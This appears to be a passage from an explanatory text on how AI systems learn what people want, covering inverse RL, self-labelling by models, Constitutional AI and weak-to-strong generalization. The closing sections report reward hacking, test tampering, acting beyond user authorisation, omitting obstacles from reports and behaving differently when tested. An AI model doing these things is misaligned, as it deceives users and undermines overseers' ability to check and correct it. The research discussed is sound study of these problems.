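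Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including ethics, honesty and fairness, and also judged how similar the actions were. Twenty language models supplied similarities too. For each model, a learner used the model's similarities while it spent 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the actions and receiving the average human rating as feedback. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

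In both stages, the learner scored higher and took fewer immoral actions the closer a model's similarities were to people's. Errors in the similarities between old and new actions hurt performance most, as the researchers had expected from the formula. The only exception among the ten scales was ratings of an action's difficulty, where human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. Human-like similarities also worked poorly when the researchers rewarded the learner for the number of characters in a description, so the benefit seems specific to human judgements.

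Models with human-like similarities might also be better in other ways, so the researchers ran more than 2,300 simulations in which they changed only the similarities, and the pattern held. Below a certain level of agreement, the learner did worse than a standard method that used no similarities. However, the unaltered similarities in these simulations came from the moral scores themselves, which gave the learner much of the information it was supposed to learn. The human ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and averaging them removed the individual differences that a personal assistant would need to learn.

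*Masked IRL* (Hwang et al., 2025) uses a language model's knowledge within IRL. A few demonstrations of a robot arm carrying a cup may all keep away from a laptop and also pass on the left, so they don't show which of these matters. The person therefore adds an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop". A language model identifies which parts of the situation the instruction makes relevant, and training penalises the reward network if its output changes when only the other parts change. The method needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier ways of combining IRL with language. However, if the language model wrongly marks something as irrelevant, the mistake will be hard to correct with further demonstrations.

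A language model can also supply the whole reward. For *Motif* (2023), Klissarov and colleagues had Llama 2 compare pairs of captions describing events in the game NetHack, then fitted a reward model to its choices. An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. When the researchers combined the reward with a goal of reaching a character called the Oracle, some agents found a substance that made them hallucinate, and they met the goal by hallucinating the Oracle instead of reaching it. The reward based on Llama 2's choices helped the agents explore, but it did not stop them from meeting the stated goal in an unintended way.

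*Eureka* (Ma and colleagues, 2023) is often cited as evidence that language models can design rewards. GPT-4 wrote reward functions as code, and they beat expert-written ones on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. People had already written a measure of success for each task, and the system used it to choose among GPT-4's drafts. The system made a known goal easy to learn, but it didn't have to infer what the goal was.

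### Evidence that people leave behind

People also reveal what they want through the condition of the places they live in. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues imagine a robot that must cross a room with a vase in its way. Nobody has mentioned the vase, but someone has been walking through the room for a long time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

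The calculation resembles Bayesian IRL, except that the observer sees only the current state $s_0$ and has to consider every history that could have led to it:

$$P(s_0 \mid R) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} P(\text{history} \mid R).$$

The maximum causal entropy model gives the probability of each history. Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase has a one in ten chance of knocking it over on each crossing, and a person who cares never knocks it over. The vase would survive 30 crossings by a person who doesn't care with probability $0.9^{30}$, or about 4 per cent. Finding it intact therefore multiplies the odds that the person cares about it by about 24.

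In small grid worlds, the robot learned to go around the vase, and in another test it inferred from a basket of apples that it should keep picking them. The method failed when the vase was too far away for the person to have reached it, because an unbroken vase was then no evidence of what she wanted. The method also requires a model of how the world works and a rough estimate of how long people have been acting in it. In a 2021 sequel, Lindner and colleagues replaced the known rules of the grid with learned networks and recovered some skills of simulated robots from a handful of states.

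People rarely state the assumptions they share, such as that a visitor shouldn't break a vase. This kind of evidence can supply some of what feedback and text leave out.

### A model that labels its own examples

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested whether a pretrained model's knowledge could replace human labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), gives the model statements such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" and searches for the set of true-or-false labels that fit together best. The score for a set of labels $D$ is

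$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - I(D).$$

The first term is high when the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the statement $x_i$ and the rest of the labels, which suggests that they all express one concept. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

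1. Label a few statements at random (eight usually works well) and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick another statement, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try all the consistent labels for the pair and keep the best-scoring combination.
4. Accept the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by an amount $\Delta$, accept it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
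5. Lower the "temperature" $T$ and return to step 2.

The search occasionally accepts a worse set, which lets it escape from a poor start. With the settings in the paper, it accepts a drop of 1 about 90 per cent of the time at first and 46 per cent of the time after 1,000 steps. When the search ends, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The probabilities below are invented, and $\alpha$ is 50, the paper's starting value.

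| Labels | Probability of each label, given the others | First term | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| Lying and hacking are more harmless | 0.60 | −102 | 0 | −102 |
| All four statements are true | 0.95 | −10 | 4 | −14 |

The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, but the penalty is still small compared with the first term, so the absurd third row scores best. Step 3 therefore removes contradictions directly. Without any consistency rule, the search for helpful and harmless answers almost always ended with the same label on every example.

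The second row is consistent, so logic cannot rule it out. It resembles the reversed planner and reward, which simplicity could not rule out either. The model favors the first row because it has learned from people's writing what "harmless" means.

The table below shows how accurately Llama 3 models judged new examples after training on labels from different sources.

| Task | The model's own labels | Correct labels | Labels from single human raters | Labels from GPT-4o |
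|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |

On a fourth task, guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, the method was 80 per cent accurate, compared with 60 per cent for human judges. Wen and colleagues distrusted results this good, so they removed the correct labels from the files and ran everything again. One of them also replicated the findings independently with different code.

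The helpfulness result matters most for learning what people want. The answer key was the majority vote of four human raters, so the result shows only that the model's own labels predicted majority opinion slightly better than training on single raters' labels did. Because the key measures what looks better to raters, the test can't show whether the model had found that or what is better for the person.

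The researchers then trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet. One learned from a reward model built on 5,000 comparisons that the pretrained model had labelled, and the other from a reward model built on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The judge was again a reward model, this time based on Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison could miss faults that the judge shares with the assistants.

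To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They gave the model pairs of poems and asked only which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun isn't part of what makes a poem good in general. The model has to get information about a private taste like this from the person who has it. People also supplied the phrase "more helpful and harmless", which gave the model much of the information that labels would otherwise provide.

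*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to a set of behaviours. Maximising coherence means finding the set with the shortest description in a code based on the model, where more probable things get shorter descriptions. This is Occam's razor again, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument concerned general programming languages, in which "he gave in to temptation" takes many bits to express, whereas it takes very few in a code learned from human writing.

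The argument still holds, because the new code already contains people's shared assumptions about wants and mistakes. The paper shows that, among the priors available in practice, a pretrained model gives the strongest worst-case guarantee, though that guarantee may still be weak. It also calls the full training process semi-supervised, although the search for coherent labels uses no supervision.

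### Feedback from written principles

Developers can also write down what they want and have a model apply it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They trained a model in two stages, using a list of 16 principles that included instructions to prefer the less harmful answer.

In the first stage, the model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model to produce the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model gave two answers to each request, and a language model given one of the principles judged which was better. The probability it assigned to each answer, such as 80 per cent for the first, became the label. The researchers trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness,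 then used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

People who talked to the resulting assistant judged it less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it gave fewer evasive answers. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on summarisation, using a model trained only to imitate demonstrations as the baseline. People preferred the summaries of the model trained with AI feedback to the baseline's 71 per cent of the time. The figure for the model trained with human feedback was 73 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance.

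Anyone can read and dispute written principles, whereas the aims implied by 100,000 clicks are hard to inspect. But how a model applies a phrase such as "less harmful" depends mostly on its own idea of harm. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM to label which answer follows a principle better, and they say people would still have to check that the model interprets the principle as intended. This check is feasible for a principle about honesty, but harder when the model is judging work that people cannot assess.

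### Whether poor labels select the right concept

Wentworth's argument requires rough labels to pick out a concept that the pretrained model already has. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of something close to this. The researchers trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

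$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

If a weak model scores 60 per cent, and a strong model scores 90 per cent when trained on correct labels but 75 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between 60 and 90. On a set of standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the training also rewarded it for keeping confident answers that disagreed with those labels. Larger models trained on weak labels copied fewer of the weak model's errors than smaller ones.

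In reward modelling, where the models predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the larger model usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. In the example above, it would score 63 instead of 75. Reward modelling is the task closest to learning what people want, so the experiment gives Wentworth's hope limited support. More training on the text of the comparisons, without their labels, increased the share recovered, but most of the gap remained.

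Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out where the improvement comes from. For predictions measured by squared error, they proved that

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement between them}.$$

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's by 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. The student does better than the teacher because it can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes. The proof assumes that the student can express the correct answer using what it learned in pretraining, and that if it can express two answers, it can also express any mixture of them.

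This explanation also gives reason for caution about human labels. Burns and colleagues pointed out that a future model may easily imitate human errors, because its training text is full of them. A pretrained model already has a concept of what a person would say, whereas GPT-4 had no ready-made concept of what GPT-2 would get wrong. If a student can reproduce the teacher's mistakes, training doesn't push it to disagree with the teacher, and the bound then doesn't guarantee any improvement.

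In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed in a simple case that contrast-consistent search can find the wrong concept. This older method looks inside a model for any signal that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. When they added a sentence giving the opinion of someone called Alice to each review, the method often found Alice's opinion, which is also consistent, instead of whether the review was positive. ICM is more accurate, at 68 per cent on helpfulness compared with 53 per cent, but it also settles on whichever concept best organises the examples.

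A student model may also behave well only where its teacher can check its answers. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), Yang and colleagues trained strong models on weak labels when two aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, conflicted. The strong models sometimes behaved as intended on questions within the weak teacher's knowledge but badly on other questions. This became more common as the gap in capability between teacher and student grew. First training a model of intermediate size reduced the problem somewhat.

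Sometimes the labels used to train a reward model fit a concept that nobody had in mind. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention these creatures, OpenAI used their answers to train further models, and several ended up mentioning mischievous creatures excessively. Any of these models could surely have explained that a user asking for help with a spreadsheet does not want to hear about goblins, but that knowledge had no effect on the reward.

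### Whose values the text contains

A prior learned from text favours the views of the people who wrote most of it. About 93 per cent of the words in GPT-3's training data were English. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put nearly 1,500 questions from American opinion polls to nine language models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models trained only to predict text gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views. Models also trained on human feedback shifted towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. Both kinds of model represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly.

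The differences between countries are larger. *Which Humans?* (Atari and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people around the world. The further a country's culture was from the United States', the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70. Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country made its answers more like those of people there, but sometimes by repeating stereotypes. These studies tested models now several generations old, so the exact figures probably no longer hold.

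An unrepresentative prior often only delays a learner that can ask questions. Suppose a want should start with a probability of 1 in 10 in some community, but the training text leads the learner to give it 1 in 1,000. If each well-chosen question doubles that probability, the learner needs about seven extra questions. The harm lasts longer when the learner has only its prior to tell a want from a mistake. A model trained mostly on one culture's views on money might treat a large gift to a cousin as a mistake when the giver considers it a duty.

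### Knowing what people want and doing it

Even a model that knows what its user wants may do something else. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that cheated on programming and research tasks. They got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the setup instead of solving the problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the models did not cheat because of a failure to understand people. The models showed awareness that the behaviour went against what users intended, and they disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

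Reminding a model of what a task's designer intended may not stop it from cheating. In results that MIRI reproduces, a model cheated 80 per cent of the time with the original instructions, and 95 per cent of the time when they also asked it to use only methods that the designer had probably intended.

A disavowal is arguably only more behaviour. A model might recognise cheating when asked about it but not consider the question while it works, which would make it more like a person who forgets their principles under pressure than one who cheats knowingly. The user gets the same result either way. The information was in the model, but training for high scores had not taught the model to act on it.

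In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe, and was not always honest about its actions.

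NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. A user who asks an agent to finish a job wants persistence, but only within limits that they seldom spell out. These accounts describe what the model did but not whether it recognised that it was exceeding its instructions, so they are weaker evidence than METR's of a gap between what a model knows and what it does.

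*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's own safety report on the two models it released in November. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting their work. Users would want to hear about such obstacles, so these omissions are clear cases where information the models had still failed to guide their behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz therefore thinks such test results will become more misleading, since a model that can tell a test from real work may behave well only in the test.
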